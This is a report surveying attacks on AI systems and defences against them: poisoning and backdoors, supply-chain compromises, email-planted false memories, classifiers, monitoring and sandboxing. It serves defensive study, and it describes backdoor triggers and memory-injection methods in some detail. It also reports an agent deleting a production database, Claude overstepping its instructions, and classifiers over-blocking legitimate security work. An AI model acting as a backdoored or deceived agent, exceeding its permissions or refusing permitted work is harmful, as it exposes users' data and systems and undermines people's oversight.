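Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also reports tracing some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and seeing MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are fairly specific, but the announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The number of exchanges also isn't enough to determine how much any rival model gained from them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

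Anthropic's countermeasures include software that looks for the same kind of request across many accounts, information sharing with other companies, and stricter checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that the resellers exploited most. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training. This is difficult without making them less useful to customers, because a clear explanation of how to solve a problem that helps a student can also be used to train a rival model.

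### Is a breach of the terms unauthorised access?

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) described the alleged distillation as a violation of Anthropic's terms of service. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed it in a longer-running debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Whether the alleged conduct was also unauthorised access depends on what uses Anthropic had permitted and for whom.

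Suppose a start-up opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a small model on the answers, although the provider's terms forbid this. This is a breach of contract rather than unauthorised access, because the start-up had permission to send the requests and read the answers. Even if the answers are the provider's data, using them without permission should not count as unauthorised access. Otherwise the term would cover any customer who put an answer to a forbidden use, and would no longer distinguish intrusion from breach of contract.

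Access gained under a false identity can be unauthorised even when every request passes authentication and somebody pays for it. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a laboratory that it refuses to serve has no permission to use Claude through accounts with invented owners. The case is even clearer when a provider bans an account and the same people return under another name, because the provider has expressly withdrawn its permission. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of withdrawn permission in the Power Ventures case.

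If Anthropic's account is accurate, the three laboratories' access was unauthorised because they used fraudulent accounts, not because of the distillation. The distinction also affects which defences work, since better identity checks could keep out a laboratory that invents customers but won't stop one that pays a real customer to collect the answers.

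## Tampering with training data, model files and stored memory

Poisoning (altering data that a model learns from or later consults) can create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its context, and then it does something the attacker chose. It can pass ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

The effects of poisoning usually last longer than those of prompt injection. If a stranger's email hijacks a company's assistant, the attack normally ends when the employee deletes the email and starts a new conversation. A poisoned model, file or memory entry is still there the next day and can affect people who never received the email. An attacker can also combine the two, using an injection to write a false entry into the assistant's memory.

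### The 250-document study

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. An attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, to control 0.1%.

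*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

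The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was already noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at all of them with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000.

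| Model size | Training text | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016%, or one token in 619,000 |

The attack worked at least as well on the largest model as on the smallest, though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller. In a chart from Anthropic's account of the study, perplexity rose by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by 400 or more in the others.

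Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The main pretraining result covers only a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, which is simple to plant and does fairly little damage. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest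 model tested was small by commercial standards.

The researchers could also put their documents directly into the training data. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any text into a developer's dataset, more than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could add more text to that page.

### Later studies of access and survival

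Earlier work on how attackers could get text into training data had mostly considered well-known sources such as Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at public discussion sections, where outsiders can add text to other people's web pages. They also developed a method for estimating whether planted text survives the collection of web pages and the developer's filtering. They concluded that these sections are a possible route into training data, so an attacker may not need their own website.

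In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each one on only clean data to act as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in an ordinary file path, which could appear in the user's own request.

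| Model size | Success with a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once, so their 92.7% success rate is compatible with a rate of only about 8% for a single attempt. Even an 8% rate would be alarming in a product that handles thousands of requests a day.

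Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. The backdoor also hardly showed in the raw models until clean training taught them the format in which agents receive requests.

However, 0.1% of the training text was 100 million tokens, about 240 times the poison used in the 250-document experiments. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 shorter documents, totalling about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's 420,000. The success rate was 1.4% in that test, which was a single training run with the rare string. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but a dangerous one survived reliably only with far more poisoned text. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be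 at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size in their experiments, but this is an extrapolation because their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

### The supply chain

Most companies that build an assistant don't train its model. They assemble the system from other people's work, and each part gives an attacker another place to tamper:

- **Datasets** for fine-tuning may contain poisoned examples.
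- **Downloaded weights** may contain a backdoor. An engineer can read a program's source code, but cannot read billions of numbers and see what they will do.
- **Model files** may contain more than weights. Some older formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, and some models come with separate code that the user has to permit.
- **Software packages** connect the model to everything else, and run with the permissions of whoever installs them.
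- **Skills**, which are add-on folders of instructions and scripts for agents, can carry both hostile text and hostile code.

The largest of the recent compromises described here involved LiteLLM, a software package that lets a program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of software. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had obtained a publishing token after compromising another tool, Trivy. Their code ran on installation and stole passwords, keys and files.

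PyPI blocked the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically, which explains how the code spread so fast. The same exposure led to a malicious release of a second package, telnyx. Attackers who steal developers' keys through one compromised package can use them to tamper with those developers' own packages.

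This attack would have worked on any popular package and did not exploit a language model. But software like LiteLLM often runs where API keys for several model providers are stored, and thieves can use or resell those keys.

Documented cases of tampering with model files have so far had a smaller reach. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Five were malicious, with a total of 2,428 downloads, which the title counts as victims. Two contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fetch and run a script.

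All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which arranges the system instructions, the request and other text before the model reads them. Someone who alters the template can therefore add text to every conversation without changing the weights. Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available that day on another site, Ollama. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

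ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a separate case that month, in which the code supplied with a supposed Llama model included a program for stealing credentials. The security company JFrog traced the program to an AI agent, which had tested it on its own machine and published its own API key as a result. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

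### Poisoned memory and document stores

An attacker can also tamper with the information a model consults, without changing the model itself. Suppose a stranger's email claims that a supplier has a new address for contracts, and the company's assistant saves this as a note. Three weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to send the supplier a revised contract, and the assistant sends it to the stranger. The employee's request was legitimate, and the email may have been deleted by then. A filter that looks for hidden commands might miss the note, because it needn't contain an instruction.

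A false document in a shared store can reach more people than a false note in the memory kept for one employee, because it affects everyone whose search returns it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn that memory can leak between users if a product doesn't keep each user's entries separate. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an attacker can plant entries in an agent's memory. It traces the problem to nine weaknesses in models, system instructions and the design of agents, so a better model alone would not remove it.

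In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated such an attack with a single email in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of this and later acted on it in a new session. They tested 56 cases on two agents. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the other agent used Anthropic's Claude Code software with the model Sonnet 4.6.

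| How the agent came to read the email | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule, with the user away | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| Because the user asked it to check the inbox | 75.0% | 48.2% |

Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either agent. The successful emails came from a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write them. Training such a model takes skill and computing power, but an attacker who has one needs little of either to produce more emails.

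When the user asked the agent to report what it had done, the attack's success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% on the Claude agent. However, OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases and the Claude agent in 33.9%. Reporting mainly made the attack visible, which helps only if the user reads the report and deletes the false memory.

Zhang and colleagues used test accounts on isolated systems and assumed that the email had already reached the inbox, so spam filters could not stop it. They also didn't test whether a false memory would persist through weeks of normal use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent still trusts weeks later, in unrelated tasks.

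People are already trying a milder version of the attack outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported numerous attempts to plant product recommendations in AI assistants' memories. A web page offers a button or link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember a certain company as the best choice. The number of attempts that changed a later answer may be much smaller. A biased recommendation is harder to notice than a stolen contract because it looks like ordinary advice.

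### Remedies and their gaps

| Remedy | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The origin of a dataset, file or memory entry | False or hostile material from a familiar source |
| Signed files | Evidence of who published a file and that it hasn't changed since | A stolen signing key, or a publisher who signs a poisoned file |
| Safe file formats | Weights that load without running code | Backdoors in the weights and hostile text in templates |
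| Scanning | Detection of known malware and suspicious data | New malware and poison that looks ordinary |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version | Damage already done, and poison older than the backup |

Signing helps most when somebody changes a file after its publisher releases it. In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious versions came through the project's real account, so checking which account had published them would not have helped. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly, and attaching a record of how each release was made. Users could then notice a release that bypassed the project's normal process, but not one made by an attacker who had taken over that process.

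Developers can also use a lock file, which lists the exact packages an application needs and a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. An application with a lock file would have kept its old copy of LiteLLM, but if a developer had updated the lock file during the attack, it would have listed the malicious version instead.

A waiting period covers part of that gap. PyPI suggests refusing any release less than, for example, three days old, which would easily have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. Urgent security fixes would also arrive late, however, unless the developer made an exception for them. Thirteen users reported the LiteLLM attack. If everyone waited, there would be fewer early users to report such attacks, and PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who scan new releases.

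Filtering poisoned documents out of training data is difficult because the few that remain may be enough for the attack to work. If 250 poisoned documents suffice and an attacker plants 2,500, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. Poisoned documents can also be hard to recognise, and the more effective ones in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary technical writing. However, a developer can use a very strict filter, because throwing out a few million harmless pages does little harm to a large dataset. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects them, but this advantage is smaller if the developer doesn't know what to look for.

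To protect stored memory, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the source of each entry, asking the user to confirm sensitive ones and keeping a log of changes. A company that discovers a hostile email can then use these records to find and delete every note that came from it. The records are less useful once the assistant has merged several notes into a summary, because a false claim may no longer have a clear source. Confirmation can also fail, because an employee may well approve a plausible new address for a supplier.

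A company can easily restore a memory or document store from a backup if it knows when the poisoning happened. If a false note went unnoticed for three weeks, last week's backup will also contain it, while restoring a month-old backup erases everything the assistant has saved since. A model poisoned in its first round of training may have no clean version to restore, because the poisoned documents may be spread through the whole dataset. The developer would have to find them and train again from the start.

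## Detecting attacks and training models to resist them

A developer who can't keep every poisoned document, false note and hostile email out of a system can still try to recognise an attack when it arrives. They can train the model to prioritise some sources over others, add classifiers that check the text going in and coming out, or monitor what the system does.

| Defence | What it works from | When it acts | What it can miss |
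|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of instructions | The whole context, including the markers between its parts | While the model produces its answer | False information that contains no instruction |
| Input classifier | Text on its way to the model | Before the model answers | Text that is harmful only in a particular situation |
| Output classifier | The answer, sometimes together with the request | During or after the answer | An ordinary-looking answer that serves the attacker |
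| Monitoring | Tool calls, account activity and logs | Before an action, or after it | Misuse that resembles normal work |

### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared existing language models to an operating system that gives every program, even a stranger's, full control of the machine. They proposed training models to prioritise instructions by source, with the developer's system message highest and text from web pages and other tools lowest.

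A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless. A car dealer's chatbot should comply when a customer asks it to answer in Spanish, but ignore an order to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never received the lower-ranked one. They treated any instruction on a web page as conflicting.

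The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, including jailbreaks, which the training examples had not covered. But it did worse on two tests of harmless requests chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work.

OpenAI now uses four ranks, which OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives as system, developer, user and tool. The system rank holds OpenAI's own rules, and the developer rank belongs to the company that builds the application. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

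Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer requires answers in English, an employee asks for a summary of an email in under 100 words, and the email asks for a reply in French. The first two instructions leave only English summaries of under 100 words as acceptable responses. None is in French, so the rule drops the email's instruction.

Taken literally, this rule would not prevent the theft of a contract. If the employee asked only for a summary, sending the contract to a stranger doesn't conflict with that request, because the assistant can do both. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model ignore all instructions on web pages. OpenAI's more recent description has the model ignore *malicious* instructions in a tool's output, so the model still has to judge which ones are malicious.

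Guo and colleagues found three ways this training can go wrong. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, an AI judge may mark the model's answers incorrectly, or the model may learn to score well by refusing everything. They therefore kept the instructions simple and had a short program mark each answer. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Throughout training, another model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them based on how the model being trained responded.

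The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on graduate-level science questions stayed the same, but in ordinary chat its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Training without the harmless requests that looked forbidden raised the ranking score slightly further, to 95.7%. But that version scored 61.3% instead of 77.3% on a measure of helpfulness on sensitive requests, so a developer who tested only resistance to attack would have picked the less useful model.

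Some applications may need more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a rank for the user's saved settings, between the developer's instructions and the user's message. With k ranks, k(k − 1)/2 pairs can conflict, so going from four ranks to five raises the number from 6 to 10.

A marker records how text reached the model, which may not reveal who wrote it, however many ranks there are. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into a request, the email gets the employee's rank.

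### Classifiers

A classifier in this setting is usually a smaller model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be an attack or contain forbidden content. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the text or takes some other precaution.

An input classifier can stop an attack before the main model runs, but it has to judge the text mostly in isolation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that these classifiers don't usually catch fully developed injections, which increasingly resemble the stories con artists tell. Detecting such an injection is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

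An output classifier can judge what the model wrote, but it can't finish before the model does. A third type of classifier works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Adding one requires access to the inside of the model, which most customers who use a model through an API don't have.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, trained on examples that models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Together, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

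Checking inputs and outputs separately missed some attacks, because an answer may look harmless unless it is read alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together. This worked better but used about 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needed less. In one version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one that used three times as much compute per exchange. Together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything.

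Their final version does the first check with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations. For the activations aₜ at token t, it computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b and pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged z over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token would not condemn a whole answer. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%, and the refusal rate on harmless requests at 0.05% over a month of real traffic.

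These classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures are no evidence of protection against prompt injection.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false positive is a harmless item that a detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious item that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious.

Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

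| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, a precision of 0.94%. The detector is fairly accurate on both harmless and malicious documents, but precision is low because there are almost 10,000 harmless documents for every malicious one. In a test set where half the documents were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. A buyer who sees that figure advertised needs to ask how common attacks were in the test.

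If the company blocks everything the detector flags, it withholds about 105 harmless documents for each malicious one it stops. This is worthwhile only if letting a malicious document through does more than 105 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That could be true for an assistant that can transfer money, but is unlikely for one that summarises newsletters.

Human review avoids the wrongful blocks, but at two minutes per document, checking 10,094 alarms takes 336 hours. If the million documents arrive in a single day, the company needs 42 reviewers working eight hours each. They would see about 105 false alarms for each real attack, which would likely get them into the habit of approving documents without checking them carefully.

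The company could also raise the detector's threshold. Suppose it then flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless documents but catches 60% of the malicious ones. A single reviewer could check the 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones in a day, but 40 malicious documents would get through instead of 5. If the detector still caught 95% of malicious documents, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless ones for half its alarms to be real. In general, a detector's false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of documents that are malicious before a substantial share of its alarms are real.

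A second check helps for the same reason. If another detector with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes examined the 10,094 flagged documents, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, two detectors often misclassify the same documents, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier picked up partly different signals, which made them worth combining.

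### What detectors cost in practice

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, an independent comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), tested 13 configurations of published detectors for false positives on 805 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The worst false positive rate was 8.3% on the ordinary prompts and 22.1% on the suspicious-looking ones. One detector, WildGuard, wrongly flagged over 10% of the suspicious-looking prompts when it read only the input, but under 5% when it also read the model's answer.

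Most of the detectors added at most half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, which gave the best protection, generates step-by-step reasoning before its verdict. Its input-checking version was among the slowest detectors and used the most memory.

Wang, Ji and colleagues also gave each detector an overall score with five equally weighted parts. Two parts measure protection, and the rest reward low delay, low memory use and few false alarms. A filter that missed about 96% of attacks therefore ranked above GuardReasoner. The top-ranked detector, Prompt Guard, missed about 60%.

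The most relevant test for a company worried about hostile email used 203 prompt injections. The detectors built on language models kept working and were not themselves fooled by the injections, but their ability to flag them was "modest at best". These detectors date from 2023 to early 2025 and protected small models that are now old, so current products may do better, but independent evidence about those products is scarce. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks there.

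Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that cover broad subjects. The *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model and the user gets a notice, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would.

According to Anthropic's early data, as reported by Tech Jack Solutions, the switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average doesn't show how unevenly the false alarms are spread across users. In June, the Ukrainian report *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Sizov, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch, quoted security specialists who could hardly use the model for their work. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that it rejected even a request to read a blog post.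 Matt Suiche, another specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch.

The cause may also be text the user has never read. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on two later models cover the user's message as well as memory, search results, files and material from connected services.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies their original strictness by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is the same reasoning as in the 105-to-1 comparison, with very great harm on one side. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company nevertheless cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August. Dangerous requests are presumably rare, so nearly all the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. But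 the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through, which matters more.

### Monitoring actions and keeping logs

Monitoring can look for the effects of hostile text without having to recognise the text itself. A stranger can word an email in countless ways, but to steal a contract, they eventually have to get the assistant to send something out. The industry body Frontier Model Forum points out in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent's actions pass through the harness, the software that runs its steps and connects it to tools. This makes the harness a natural place to check and record those actions.

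OpenAI has built a check of this kind, called Safe Url, into ChatGPT. It is meant to detect when an action, such as opening a link, would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and has the agent look for another way to do the task. OpenAI says that in most of the attacks it knows of, the model refuses before this check is needed. The check can't correct a false delivery date in a summary, and when ChatGPT asks for confirmation, the protection depends on the user's answer.

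Other monitoring analyses logs after the event and can compare many requests over days or weeks, which is how Anthropic caught several intruders who were using customers' accounts. For example, an account that asks about a hundred companies' servers in one night is suspicious, even if each request alone would mean little. But the early requests have already succeeded by the time the pattern appears. Log analysis may also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which looks like an assistant's normal work.

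To be useful to an investigator, a log has to record the documents in the assistant's context as well as its final action. If a malicious email causes the assistant to send out a contract, a log of the action alone makes the theft look like the employee's decision, while a log that includes the context lets the investigator find the email. Recording this much detail puts privacy at risk, and the Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the open research problems. The Forum also warns that methods designed around actions started by people may not suit long tasks shared by several agents, where nobody can realistically review every output.

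### Attackers who adapt

Published detectors have done much worse against adaptive attacks than in their developers' own tests. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. Most of the detectors that Wang, Ji and colleagues compared gave almost no protection against one such attack.

Defenders reply that a detector can be useful without being unbeatable, because it makes attacks take more work. There is some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for a single method that would work on all eight of their forbidden questions. Against the older pair of classifiers, the four successful methods took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own count. Against the classifier that reads requests and answers together, the only successful method took 100 hours. One success is too few to establish an average, but the increase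 is what the defenders would expect. In the study by Guo and colleagues, paid testers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the newly trained model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded less often.

Guo and colleagues also found that a detector can help more against a persistent attacker than a fixed test suggests. Adding an output monitor to their trained model did little to improve its scores on a fixed set of attacks and made it less useful. But when they trained another model to attack the system, the monitor considerably slowed the attacking model's progress.

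Making an attack take more work deters only some attackers. A hundred hours is a lot for someone who wants one forbidden answer, but very little for a criminal group that can use the resulting method on thousands of companies. The defender's best hope against such a group is to detect the method early and block it everywhere.

Once a company has detected one hostile email, it can search its logs for every conversation that included it and check what information was sent out. The provider can use the same records to improve its defences. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI uses traces of newly discovered attacks to retrain its browser agent and strengthen the monitoring around it. Anthropic responded similarly to a jailbreak that had led the US government to impose export controls on its models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos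 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about. The log doesn't help the first victim of a new technique, and it may go unread if the attack does no obvious damage. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies not to rely on detection alone, and to put limits on an agent's tools and actions where no text in its context can change them.

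## Limiting what a deceived model can do

A detector that catches 95% of hostile emails still lets one in twenty through. Other defences use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when it follows an attacker's instructions.

### Ordinary limits on an assistant

Suppose the company assistant again has to check a supplier's email about a late delivery against the contract and tell the warehouse. Under least privilege, the assistant can search the mailbox, open that contract and write to the warehouse, but it can't delete emails or write to outside addresses. A stranger's email may still fool the model into writing to the stranger, but the sending tool will reject the address.

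Companies often set permissions for an account rather than a task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that access control can only allow or deny a request. Once the assistant has opened the contract, access control doesn't affect where the text goes.

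A sandbox is a closed environment with its own files and little or no network access. If the assistant writes a script to compare the dates in the two documents, the script can run there without reaching the rest of the shared drive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Configuration mistakes can do serious damage. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its sandbox gave it write access to live systems.

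Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the assistant's key to the mailbox expires after ten minutes, someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. But the key still works during the task, which is when a deceived assistant would misuse it.

Limits on outgoing traffic block the last step of data theft, sending the data to the attacker. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, lets developers list the domains it may contact and the types of request it may send. The list needs to be short, because an attacker might have an account on a permitted site.

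Finally, the employee can approve each message before it goes out. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) advise against exempting messages to coworkers from review, since a hijacked assistant could ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. They consider reviewing messages fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface, and note that even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in a message.

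### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Once per session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

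The decline is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. The approval prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

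The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a replacement to promote, "auto mode", in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. But in an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

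Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The difference suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, although plans may just deserve rejection more often.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

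- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that send nothing to the attacker, such as deleting a file.

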